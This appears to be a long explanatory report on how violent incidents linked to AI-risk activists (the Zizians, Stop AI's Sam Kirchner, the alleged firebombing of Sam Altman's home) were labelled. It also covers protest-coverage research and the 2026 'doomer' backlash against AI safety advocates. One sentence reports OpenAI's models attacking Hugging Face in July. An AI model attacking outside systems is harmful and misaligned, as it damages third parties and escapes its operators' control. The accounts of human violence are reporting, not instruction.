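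Belief in AI risk mattered here mainly because it raised the stakes. Someone who expects extinction soon, but lacks the skills for AI research or policy, may join any project that offers them a role. Brennan says that the lucky ones drift between small grants and badly run nonprofits, while the unlucky ones end up in a group like Leverage. An interviewee who knew the Zizians thought that such stakes made small matters feel so enormous that a gunfight with police seemed about as serious as a quarrel over who had washed the dishes. Brennan therefore wants the community to be honest with newcomers about their chances of getting a job in AI safety, and to talk about acts that nobody should commit, however good the argument for them seems.

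One interviewee doubted that rationalists had a special problem and suggested that they were merely "more interestingly dysfunctional" than other people. Brennan's article cannot rule that out, because it counts troubled groups among rationalists but not among, say, an equally large set of churches or start-ups.

Brennan's findings are awkward for insiders who cite the early rejection as a defence. When Leverage fell out of favour, its researchers had to justify their employer at every rationalist party, so they went to fewer and lost touch with people who might have reasoned with them. Brennan advises people with a friend in such a group to stay in touch and not make the friend defend it. The Zizians also cut themselves off, and it would be unfair to blame their former friends for that. But pushing a strange group out may protect the community's reputation while leaving nobody able to see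 what the group does next.

### Stop AI and the OpenAI lockdown

Kirchner's place in his movement is much easier to establish. He organised protests under the name "No AGI" before he helped found Stop AI. In a 2024 Stop AI press release, he said he would find "life not worth living" if AI took over scientific discovery and people's jobs.

Stop AI said in a public statement that Kirchner assaulted another member in the week of 17 November 2025, after the member refused to give him access to the group's money. He also renounced nonviolence, and the member feared he might get a weapon and use it on AI company staff. Stop AI kept him from the money, told the police and expelled him. Later on the day of the assault, he met with members, accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done. They were still in contact with him on Thursday evening and did not think he posed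 an immediate threat. On Friday morning they found his home in West Oakland unlocked and empty.

That day OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their office. The internal message, which WIRED obtained, said a man "from StopAI" had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". Shortly before 11 a.m. the police had received a call about a man making threats near the company's Mission Bay offices. On an archived police radio recording, a speaker alleged that the man might have bought weapons. A senior member of OpenAI's security team later told staff there was no sign of an active threat, but the company still asked people to remove their badges when leaving and to avoid clothes with its logo.

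Stop AI also warned security staff at the major American companies trying to build superintelligence, and then named Kirchner in public. It said it knew of no specific threat and had not believed that he had a weapon. This is hard to reconcile with the police recording, unless the caller knew more than the group did or a worry had become an allegation as people repeated it. Either way, Stop AI put Kirchner's reputation at real risk. It also gave possible targets a chance to protect themselves, but doing so meant telling the public that one of its founders might be dangerous. If Stop AI had cared only about its image, it would have had good reason to announce just the expulsion.

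Stop AI ended the statement with a message to Kirchner, saying that it cared about him, that as far as it knew he had not "crossed a line you can't come back from", and that "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the slogan badly out of place on a day when hundreds of people were afraid of being hurt. The commenter also wanted Kirchner's work on AI to be over for good and complained that Stop AI did not seem to agree. Someone else replied that the group presumably meant only that he had not yet seriously harmed anyone. The message might have helped bring Kirchner home, but the people who were afraid of him could also read it.

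Everyone agreed that Kirchner had belonged to Stop AI, and they differed mostly over whether he still did. OpenAI's staff described him as "from" the group, while WIRED called him "previously associated" with it. Stop AI described him as "one of our members" and, a few sentences later, as expelled. Kirchner himself had posted, hours before the lockdown, that he was no longer part of it. None of these descriptions was false, but a reader who saw only one could conclude either that Stop AI had a dangerous member or that a stranger was misusing its name.

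WIRED also named Stop AI, No AGI and PauseAI in one sentence, as groups whose supporters had protested outside AI companies. PauseAI US issued its own statement to separate itself from the other two, condemning violence and threats "categorically" and calling Stop AI "a completely separate organization". As an example of the illegal tactics behind the split, it said Kirchner and his co-founder had wanted to chain themselves to OpenAI's doors. Volunteers for PauseAI US must sign a commitment to nonviolence and obey the law. Organisers check placards before a protest, reject images of blood, and assign somebody to keep the pavement clear.

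PauseAI US also disclosed that it had worked with Kirchner on a protest outside OpenAI in February 2024, when he was still using the name No AGI. An opponent could have used this against it. The joint protest means that the claim to be "completely separate" is true only from the founding of Stop AI onwards. This history also makes the rest of the statement more believable, because PauseAI US had broken with Kirchner over his methods well before anyone feared that he would hurt people.

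WIRED reported no arrest or charge. The evidence for the assault is Stop AI's account, and people who knew him feared a future attack on AI developers.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

According to Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), Daniel Moreno-Gama is accused of travelling from Texas and throwing a firebomb at Altman's home at about 4 a.m. on 10 April, setting fire to an outside gate. Less than an hour later, he allegedly hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security guards that he had come "to burn it down and kill anyone inside". Nobody was hurt, and police arrested him there with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document about AI's danger to humanity and "our impending extinction". The document also contained threats against Altman, and its author wrote that if he was going to urge others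 to kill, "I must lead by example".

Prosecutors say the document included the names and addresses of AI executives, ABC7 San Francisco reported. California has charged Moreno-Gama with attempted arson and the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard. Together, those charges could carry a sentence of 19 years to life in prison. Federal prosecutors have charged him with possessing an unregistered firearm and damaging property with explosives. The US attorney, Craig Missakian, promised to treat the attack as "an act of domestic terrorism".

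Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in the state case. In July 2026 his lawyer said he had acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. He has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a court orders treatment instead of a trial, but the defence was not asking for it at that stage. A judge set 19 August for his preliminary hearing, where prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial.

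If the lawyer is right, the document is weaker evidence about AI safety than it first appears. People in psychosis often form delusions from the worries around them, and a man who fell ill in another decade might have written about nuclear war or the devil. The list of addresses and the journey from Texas suggest planning, and the FBI's acting head in San Francisco called the attack "planned, targeted", but a person in psychosis can still plan. Even if illness explains why this particular reader turned violent, the warnings about extinction might explain why he allegedly chose Altman.

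PauseAI called the suspect "a lone individual", but two months later the police were unsure whether he had acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that they were trying to identify a young woman who had called his hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout for him. He had spent that night in Redding, in far northern California, for reasons the authorities have not given, and a housekeeper later found a gun in his San Francisco hotel room. The phone call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, but it is a reason for groups to be careful about describing a suspect's associates while detectives are looking for them.

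According to PauseAI, he posted 34 messages on its server over about two years, roughly one every three weeks, and none explicitly called for violence. Moderators flagged one as ambiguous and sent him a warning, but they banned him only after the attack. One moderator then began deleting his messages, as the group normally does after a ban, until colleagues realised that investigators might need them. PauseAI did not say how many had been deleted by then. The group deserves credit for admitting this, but the deletions matter more than the number of messages he posted, because its usual way of distancing itself from a banned user nearly destroyed the evidence that would support its account. Discord, the company that runs the platform, also banned him.

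PauseAI also argued in the statement that people who fear for their future will look for something to do, and that without peaceful organisations they would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. This is plausible, and Brennan's findings about isolation lend it some support. Moreno-Gama's case fits the argument poorly, however, because he had found such an organisation and his involvement never went beyond its chat server.

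The Future of Life Institute's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, called the attack a "despicable and utterly indefensible act" and asked law enforcement to hold those responsible to account. He did not mention the suspect's beliefs or connections. PauseAI had to say much more because the suspect had been on its server.

A headline can give readers a label that the report itself does not use. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) described the suspect as "opposed to artificial intelligence" in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, their report for the Associated Press. They summarised PauseAI's statement and never used the word "doomer". *Fortune* published their report under a headline that called him "a 20-year-old AI doomer", while other outlets ran much the same text under a headline about a man "accused in Molotov cocktail attack".

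Opponents used the word to assign blame. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, wrote on X that "the doomers" should look hard at "what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*. Other users replied that AI executives had themselves often warned of catastrophe. The reply is partly fair. Altman has described extreme dangers, and someone could have come to believe in "our impending extinction" by listening to the industry. The companies therefore share whatever responsibility comes with such warnings, but this does not reduce the movement's part.

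The San Francisco district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, blamed "incendiary rhetoric" about AI without naming a side. Altman also asked for calmer language but said that fear of AI was justified. Agustín Covarrubias, a co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, thought it wrong to blame the AI safety community. But of the insiders who spoke in those first days, he came closest to accepting that the community had a duty to prevent radicalisation. He said that arguments with such high stakes can be mistaken for permission to act violently, and that prevention "needs to be an active, ongoing effort".

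Days before the attack on Altman's home, somebody fired shots into the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor who had backed a data centre in his district. Gibson said he found a note under his doormat reading "No data centers". The police did not share details of a suspect or a motive. The note could have come from a neighbour angry about electricity bills or noise, or from somebody who feared superintelligence. Nothing in it suggests contact with an AI safety group.

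Without a suspect, there was no Discord account to search and no organisation to question. The Bridging Divides Initiative, a research group at Princeton that tracks political violence, had counted at least six cases in a year in which local officials were threatened or harassed over AI policy or data centres. That total is useful for judging the danger to councillors, but anyone who cites it as a measure of violence by "doomers" is attributing local disputes about land and power to a movement that may have had nothing to do with them.

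### The six tests applied

The table lists the known facts alongside the six tests of belonging. It covers any ties the Zizians had to the rationalist and AI safety institutions LaSota had known, and any ties the two men had to groups that campaign on AI risk.

| Test | The Zizians | Sam Kirchner | Daniel Moreno-Gama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | LaSota rejects "Zizian" and had publicly attacked CFAR and MIRI | Campaigned openly to stop AGI, then said he had left Stop AI | Allegedly wrote against AI; officials have cited no claim to belong to a group |
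| Formal role | LaSota attended workshops, with no known post | Co-founder and organiser of Stop AI until his expulsion | None, according to PauseAI; Tan cites six Discord tags |
| Material support | None shown for the violence | Stop AI refused him its money | None, according to PauseAI |
| Motive | Disputed: decision theory, anarchism, revenge or illness, with no AI target | Colleagues feared an attack on AI developers | Fear of extinction, according to the complaint; his lawyer says psychosis |
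| Endorsement | None known from rationalist leaders | None; Stop AI told the police and warned the companies | None; PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute condemned the attack |
| Personal history | Strong for LaSota, weaker for some others | Strong: years of protests, including one with PauseAI US | Slight: 34 messages on PauseAI's public server |

Only Kirchner clearly passes the test of formal role, and his role was in a small group that PauseAI US had already refused to work with. The column for the Zizians is the least reliable because it treats several people with different histories as one person. Snyder, for example, may have known LaSota mainly by reading her blog, and he would score differently from someone who joined her at the 2019 protest.

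All three cases came to public attention because people had died or were afraid. Reporters don't write stories about a forum user who posts something ambiguous, gets a warning and never attacks anyone. To judge whether PauseAI's moderators missed a useful signal, we would need to know how many other people they had warned. If they had warned 200 people in all and only Moreno-Gama went on to attack anyone, reporting every warned user to the police would have been wrong 199 times.

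Case reports can't show whether Stop AI's warning prevented an attack. It may have saved lives if Kirchner meant to attack someone, but the events of that Friday would look the same if he never did. A few headlines and posts on X also can't show how most journalists described these people, or whether any voter or legislator thought worse of AI safety afterwards.

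## Studies of news coverage: how reporters sort activists

Researchers have collected tens of thousands of news articles about older protest movements. Many start from the "protest paradigm," a routine way of writing about protest that journalists learn in training and in newsrooms. Reporters who follow it focus on disorder and protesters' appearance, get their facts from police and other officials, and leave out most of what the protesters want.

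*News Coverage and Social Protest* (McLeod, 2007) reviews the early work. Todd Gitlin argued in 1980 that American media exaggerated the communist element in the movement against the Vietnam War. In 1984, Pamela Shoemaker concluded that the more radical a group is, the more negatively journalists treat it. McLeod and James Hertog then studied protests in Minneapolis and found that coverage played up violence and flag-burning by a minority of anarchists and anti-war protesters. They also noticed that journalists treat disapproving bystanders as representative of the public.

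These habits make it hard for small groups to get coverage without doing something that draws criticism. The Minneapolis media largely ignored a campaign against pornography until demonstrators ransacked an adult bookshop, and then criticised the campaign harshly.

McLeod and Hertog judge how radical a group is by its goals and, separately, by its tactics. PauseAI and Stop AI want similarly drastic changes, but PauseAI pursues them lawfully while Stop AI is willing to break the law. PauseAI should therefore get noticeably better coverage if reporters respond mainly to tactics, but its rules for protesters will do little to improve its coverage if they respond mainly to goals.

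McLeod looked for the limits of the paradigm in the *Los Angeles Times*' coverage of the "Day without Immigrants", large, peaceful marches held in May 2006. He analysed 33 articles and nine letters from four days. Reporters interviewed many marchers, and some were surprised enough by the light traffic to write about it. But no article explained the underlying issues in detail, so the marchers' good behaviour seems to have brought them a friendly tone but little attention to their demands. They also had advantages that AI protesters lack, including huge numbers, many immigrants among the paper's readers, and employers who wanted immigrant labour.

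### How researchers code an article

To test the paradigm on a larger scale, researchers write a codebook of questions to answer for every article, such as whether the headline mentions an arrest, whom the reporter quotes first, and whether the article states at least one demand. One common scheme sorts articles into riot, confrontation, spectacle and debate, and only the debate articles give much space to the protesters' reasons.

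Two people usually code the same sample separately, so that the researchers can check whether the questions have clear answers. A high rate of agreement can be misleading, because coders who both nearly always answer "no" will agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of articles on which the coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each coder sees a riot frame in 10% of articles and they agree on 90% of them. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is a mediocre 0.44. Anyone coding whether articles present a person as part of AI safety would probably have the same problem, since most articles about AI never mention the movement.

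*Troublemakers in the Streets* covers 27,496 articles about domestic protest in eight British national newspapers over 26 years. Throughout the period, most articles used frames linked to the protest paradigm, but a growing number used frames that made the protest look legitimate. Some articles did both, so counting only hostile articles would miss part of what readers saw. Studies also differ in what they count as the paradigm. The preprint *Measuring the Protest Paradigm* examines whether measures of which details journalists select agree with measures of how journalists frame them.

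### German coverage of two climate groups

German climate protest is a useful comparison for AI safety because a moderate group and a disruptive one campaigned on the same problem at the same time. Fridays for Future holds school strikes and mostly legal marches, while members of the Last Generation glued themselves to roads. *From disruptive protests to disrupted news frames* (Meyer, Farjam and colleagues, 2025) compared coverage of the two groups in 6,632 articles from 21 outlets with different politics.

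The researchers used software to pick out the words most closely associated with each group and to score the language for emotions such as anger. They then read articles to check and refine the results. They found three frames: global climate justice, extremism, and crime and legality. In *Polarised Media Framing of Climate Protests in Germany and Australia*, his notes on an earlier presentation of the data, the media scholar Axel Bruns (2024) warned that these were still only collections of keywords. Reading the articles mattered because a keyword count can miss the difference between a reporter who calls someone an extremist and one who quotes a denial.

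Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, a summary by the Hamburg research group that did the study, reports that outlets across the political spectrum covered the Last Generation mainly in terms of extremism and crime, but usually presented Fridays for Future together with its demands. Right-leaning, populist and tabloid outlets wrote about crime and extremism more often, and conservative papers such as *Bild* and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* used angrier language even about Fridays for Future. *The Framing of Disruptive and Non-Disruptive Climate Protests* (2024), Bruns's notes on another talk, records that moderate outlets covered the Last Generation in much the same tone that far-right outlets used for Fridays for Future.

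Part of this is accurate reporting, since people who block roads end up in court and an article about a trial will contain words about crime. Differences between outlets covering the same group are better evidence of editorial choice.

For PauseAI the result is fairly encouraging, since German reporters could tell a law-abiding group from a disruptive one. But they were comparing two famous organisations, and few reporters know the AI groups as well. Even so, Fridays for Future's typical keywords in Germany fell between climate justice and extremism, while in about 3,200 Australian articles they fell mostly under climate justice. This difference doesn't show whether the Last Generation damaged Fridays for Future's coverage. The German articles start in 2019, before the Last Generation existed, so researchers could check whether the coverage changed after it appeared.

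*Polarisation in Mainstream and Social Media Coverage of German Climate Protests* (Bruns, 2024) reports that the language of coverage became much more hostile after one Berlin protest blocked an ambulance on its way to a traffic accident.

*Media Coverage of Climate Activist Groups in Germany* (2025) used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to analyse all online articles about the two groups in major German newspapers in 2022 and 2023. Its findings largely agree with Meyer's. Newspapers portrayed the Last Generation more negatively than Fridays for Future and as more violent, and gave less information about climate change when writing about it. However, a smaller study, which Bruns also summarised, found that three newspapers rated the Last Generation more positively than Fridays for Future over four months. Two of the three were left-wing or centre-left, which may explain the result.

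### The same two groups on X

Alongside news coverage, a much faster argument takes place on social media. In *From Disruptive Protests to Disrupted Networks*, Meyer, Pröschel and Brüggemann (2025) examined about five million German posts on X from 2022 and 2023. They coded 2,830 items by hand and used software to map who shared whose posts and to detect hate speech and offensive language.

Posts about the Last Generation drew nearly ten times as much engagement as posts about Fridays for Future, but the attention was much less friendly. Support exceeded opposition by 71% to 29% for Fridays for Future, but by only 53% to 47% for the Last Generation, according to Climate Matters' *Study of the Month* on the X data. Opponents used toxic language twice as often when addressing supporters as people did within their own camps. Supporters showed no similar rise when addressing opponents.

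The researchers call the backlash "connective counteraction", meaning that opponents formed their own network around the protests. The Last Generation's supporters also defended their group more extensively than Fridays for Future's supporters defended theirs. A shocking act can therefore strengthen both sides while drawing attention away from the policy question.

Some of this language also appears in newspapers. Pröschel, Brüggemann and Meyer compared about 1.7 million posts and reposts with some 7,000 articles and found very similar wording in both. Right-wing and populist outlets used the hostile online frames much more often than other outlets did. Influence appeared to run in both directions between posts and articles. If the same holds for AI, a reporter who takes "doomer" from X may be borrowing a word that other reporters helped to spread.

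### What studies of AI coverage have measured

Researchers have published several content analyses of AI news since the start of 2025, and most sort articles by risk or by tone. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) covers news from 27 countries. Societal risks ranked first of six categories, existential risks fifth, and environmental risks last. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares six countries and finds that attention to every type of risk except privacy and security varied between them.

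*Disappointment or hype*, an analysis of three leading American dailies, found mostly cautious coverage. The tone was more positive when developers or vendors were the only people discussing their own tools, which suggests that a reporter's choice of sources affects tone. *Framing Generative AI* (2026) examines whom elite American media quote and hold responsible. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes research that found frequent comparisons of AI to nuclear weapons or climate change in three newspapers. *Perceptions of AI* (2026), by the media-monitoring firm CARMA, examines framing, trust and responsibility in 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026, a period that includes the attack on Altman's home.

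None of these researchers set out to count how often journalists attach a movement's name to a person. A researcher could feasibly do this for the April attack by collecting every article about it and recording the label in the headline, the label in the text, the contact with PauseAI that the reporter described, and whether the group got to reply. Until somebody does, claims that "the media" smear or shield AI safety rest on examples.

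### Too much association, or too little

After the attack, PauseAI complained that commentators had tied a peaceful group to a violent stranger. Climate activists have a similar complaint. *'Hysterics, terrorists, elites'* (Limb, 2023) reported on a study by the research organisation ISD of how English, French and German outlets framed hostile stories about climate activism.

Weiss-Blatt makes the opposite complaint in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. She argues that reporters quote warnings of catastrophe without telling readers that the speakers come from the rationalist and EA communities, or that a few rich donors pay for much of their work. She wants journalists to ask who is giving the warning, what ideas shaped it and who funds it. For example, she thinks reports on the Future of Life Institute's lobbying for strict rules should mention that it received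 a cryptocurrency donation worth more than half a billion dollars in 2021.

That is a reasonable request, since readers would want the same information about an expert with oil company funding and could still accept the argument. Weiss-Blatt is less convincing on how often reporters fail, because she says she found little in-depth coverage but gives no count. She also says that alarming stories dominated AI coverage in 2023. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* ranks existential risk low, which seems to count against her, but a ranking of articles doesn't measure readership. A *Guardian* writer gave better support for her claim, saying that a piece on AI's worst cases had five times as many readers as one on its best.

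Her own labels are broad. She writes that "AI doomsayers" want to stop developers "by any means necessary", and lists talk of burning down laboratories and shooting developers without naming anyone who said it. That description is wrong for PauseAI, which bars violence. She also quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, boasting that its ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. If that is true, a reporter who consistently disclosed rationalist ties would have to do so for many of the executives building AI as well as for the activists trying to stop them.

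In August 2025 *The New York Times* published a profile of the rationalists by Cade Metz that drew both kinds of criticism. SFist, a San Francisco news site, found it remarkable that the article never mentioned the Zizians and wondered, without giving evidence, whether a rationalist had called in a favour at the paper. It acknowledged that the *Times* had covered the group thoroughly a month earlier. In that July report, Yudkowsky, a leading rationalist, discussed the connection, saying that early rationalists made a point of tolerating weird people, some of whom turned out to be "genuinely crazy".

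The profile was critical in other respects. It stressed the community's resemblance to a religion and quoted a Harvard chaplain, Greg Epstein, who thought it was close to being a cult. That made the omission harder to defend, because an article about whether a community is cult-like should at least mention the violent group that grew out of it. An article about a rationalist's research on AI models would not have that reason to mention the group.

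The rationalist writer Zack Davis objected to the religious comparison. In emails to Metz, which he later published, he argued that people had joined because they found the arguments about AI true, whatever comfort or sense of purpose came with them. Metz had said in an earlier conversation that he could recognise what people would do from "their proximity to that ideology". Davis thought this might be right and asked which traits Metz had in mind. When he asked again in October, Metz answered that it was a different way of looking at the world, but did not name any traits.

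Without those details, a person's ties to a community are a poor guide to what they will go on to do. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, was an early poster on LessWrong, and LaSota came through the same community.

### Finer labels

Some newsrooms have tried to replace one broad label with several narrower ones. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) called Yudkowsky an "AI safety evangelist". Within weeks, a guide republished by ITPro Today classed him as a doomer instead, though it described the groups as fluid and noted that insiders disagreed on basic definitions.

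An NPR report carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) used "AI Doomers", in quotation marks, for people who say it is time to "hit the brakes". It featured Nate Soares, who heads MIRI and is Yudkowsky's co-author, and soon turned to what "researchers into AI safety" think. "Doomer" describes a belief and "researcher" describes a job. Soares fits both labels, but a safety researcher who opposes a pause fits only "researcher", and a PauseAI volunteer with no technical training fits only "doomer" and may hate the name.

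Schneier on Security sorts people by their main concern, such as far-off dangers, present harms or profit. This works for a professor who studies biased software but badly for Anthropic's founders, who fear catastrophe, sell AI and warn governments about it.

The Philadelphia Inquirer avoided some of these problems in April 2026 by describing relationships. It reported that the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects to make AI safety content, and that the institute's application form mentioned plans to spend $100,000 a month. It also said that the movement's new allies did not necessarily share its most extreme fears, and that some creators who had worked with it posted mostly about other things. Readers could learn who paid for a video without having to conclude that the person in it belonged to the movement.

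## The record of opponents' labels: doomer, cult and effective altruist

Unlike most reporters, opponents of AI regulation often use labels to make readers discount what somebody says. An easy way to do that is to name the whole movement after its least popular part. Since 2023 they have relied on "doomer", "cult" and "effective altruist", and in September 2026 the Pentagon used "effective altruist" in a slogan.

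### From 2023 to the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Effective altruism was an easy target before most people had heard of AI safety. Its best-known representative, Sam Bankman-Fried, ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. His fraud conviction damaged the movement's reputation, as Scribner recounts in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026). In a June 2023 essay, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the fear of AI a cult and described people in safety jobs as "paid to be doomers". Many later attacks make the same two accusations, that people worried about AI hold strange beliefs and that someone is paying them.

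People other than opponents also used the doomer label. In July 2023 the *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose called Anthropic "the white-hot center of AI doomerism", a phrase Newton recalls in *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026). Newton adds that until recently people mostly made fun of the company for it.

Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies. In August 2025 it helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC, or political committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money to candidates. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the PAC started with more than $100 million from the firm, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, and aimed to discourage politicians from regulating AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman whose RAISE Act would set safety standards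 for AI. Bores was far from the lead in a crowded Democratic primary for Congress, and the attack boosted his campaign, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately alleged that some safety advocates were serving themselves or billionaire backers. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reported that safety groups saw the allegations as an attempt to intimidate critics. The next month Sacks called the supposed network the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Fortune (2025) reported his claim that Bankman-Fried, Moskovitz and other EA billionaires had manufactured the public's distrust of AI in a $1 billion plot.

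The label was already in use when somebody firebombed Altman's gate in April 2026, and within days another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, blamed "the doomers". Five months later, a resignation set off the largest campaign.

### September 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. The post is usually dated to 8 September, though Newton dates it to 7 September. Coxon wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and the post drew 159 million views within days. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

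On 11 September the hosts of *All-In*, the technology and politics podcast that Sacks co-hosts, spent much of their episode on the idea that "doomers" had orchestrated the alarm. They called it a "psyop" tied to the midterm elections and to the commercial threat from open-source AI, according to Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*. The next day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development of AI. Altman and Elon Musk backed him that weekend.

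Donald Trump answered on Monday 14 September with six posts on his social network. He called the idea of AI "taking over the World" and destroying humanity a "HOAX", and described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports that he called opponents "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" and accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". He also credited his administration with stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, a claim that makes little sense if the danger is imaginary. The same day he phoned the *All-In* conference in Los Angeles and told the audience that robots would not take over. Basu thinks Trump was adding his own grievances to a story that his Silicon Valley allies were already telling.

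By Tuesday a Pentagon account had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, Scribner reports. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruism of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission, according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). The Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which it had tried to label a security risk. By 17 September the administration was running a meme campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy, according to *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026).

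The feud was less sudden than Gyauch-Lewis (2026) suggests in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, which traces it to the Pentagon's "seemingly unprompted" post. Sacks had already been naming EA's donors for ten months.

Sacks also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, as Hallas reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026) on 16 September. Lambert (2026) had already given the opposite account in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*. He thought that Coxon had stumbled into a "powder keg", unaware of what would follow, and that many people had done similar things before without effect. This was only Lambert's impression, and he had no record of whom Coxon spoke to, but the history fits his account better. Another safety researcher had left Anthropic in February to little notice, and Hubinger had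 been issuing such warnings for years. In July, OpenAI's models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which gave the public a reason to listen without any orchestration.

In the week of 21 September, a memo by a Trump political adviser who does not work in the White House began to circulate there. The adviser named Amodei as one of the people who "built the [EA] network", according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. The adviser also accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The shrimp refer to EA's interest in animal welfare.

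The claim about Amodei is wrong if it means that he founded EA. Two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, started the movement in 2009, and Amodei says he is not a member. However, *Time* found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders. Of the six tests set out earlier, Amodei fails the self-description test but has a good deal of personal history with EA, so the label "effective altruist" is disputable for him.

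Opponents singled out Amodei partly out of personal dislike. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's allies saw him as an easy foil, and a senior official recalled the White House advising against a meeting with the president because "Dario's a little too weird". Altman and Musk had also called for a slower pace, but the label stuck mainly to Amodei.

### What the Model Republic study counted

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) tried to measure the campaign while it was going on. Tyler Johnston runs the Midas Project, an AI company watchdog, and the newsletter Model Republic published his analysis on 25 September. With help from AI tools, he ran keyword searches on X that found more than 10,000 posts and led him to dozens of accounts promoting the idea that AI safety is a bought campaign.

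He then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling EA a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and arguing that existing liability law can replace regulation. People had long made versions of these arguments, but each spiked immediately after Coxon's resignation. Johnston thinks Amodei's essay probably explains the sudden interest in METR.

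Johnston attributes much of the activity to an overlapping web of accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political operatives. He names these:

- Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, advocacy groups with industry ties
- Alliance for the Future, which opposes regulation and does not disclose its donors
- Andreessen Horowitz, which pays for some of this advocacy
- the White House, whose account shared the Pentagon's line about Americanism
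- the *All-In* podcast
- a handful of commentators whose links to the industry are uncertain

He also found heavy posting by people with no known industry ties, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger". A few, including Jim Stewartson, were on the left and dismissed safety fears as industry hype.

Hashim and Irwin describe an electorate that wants AI regulation, so a super PAC that opposes regulation may do better by calling its supporters "doomers" than by attacking what they propose. Johnston thinks the aim was to make "AI should be regulated" sound like extremism.

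His evidence shows that industry-linked accounts took a large part in the backlash, but it is much weaker on whether they coordinated it. He searched for the words that attackers use, so his sample cannot show what share of all criticism came from accounts with industry ties. The spikes also mean little on their own, because Coxon's post was the biggest AI story of the year on X, and posts defending EA may well have spiked in the same week. A fairer measure would be the share of posts about AI safety that used each attack before and after Coxon's post.

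Sorting is another weak point. Keyword searches have the same trouble with quoted insults here as in the German coverage of climate protest. Counting the argument about liability law as a line of attack also makes the campaign look bigger, because that argument is an ordinary policy position that a lawyer with no stake in AI could hold. Johnston also belongs to the side under attack. He concedes that many well-funded groups are pushing warnings about AI and that "any powerful interest group deserves skepticism", but complains that the accusation also fits the people making it.

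Better evidence of organisation comes from outside his data. A political adviser wrote the White House memo, and somebody circulated it. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, reports that Sacks now co-chairs the president's science council and that Andreessen and Sacks's co-host David Friedberg also sit on it. Basu also reports that Sacks has endorsed a midterm operation of more than $100 million to punish candidates who favour tougher rules. People who share a podcast, investments and access to the president could produce a burst of similar posts without anybody giving an order.

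### Asking who pays

The labellers' strongest argument is that a few very rich people sincerely came to believe that AI might end the world, and paid for institutes, fellowships and campaigns that now press governments to act on that belief. Fortune reported that Weiss-Blatt has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium, and that she traces much of their money to a small circle of donors. A legislator who hears from ten of these groups may think that ten independent bodies agree, when one foundation pays for most of them.

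People also move between the funders, the nonprofits and the companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The foundation's former leader, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister. The White House memo covers such ties under the heading "The Anthropic knot". Voters are entitled to ask about them.

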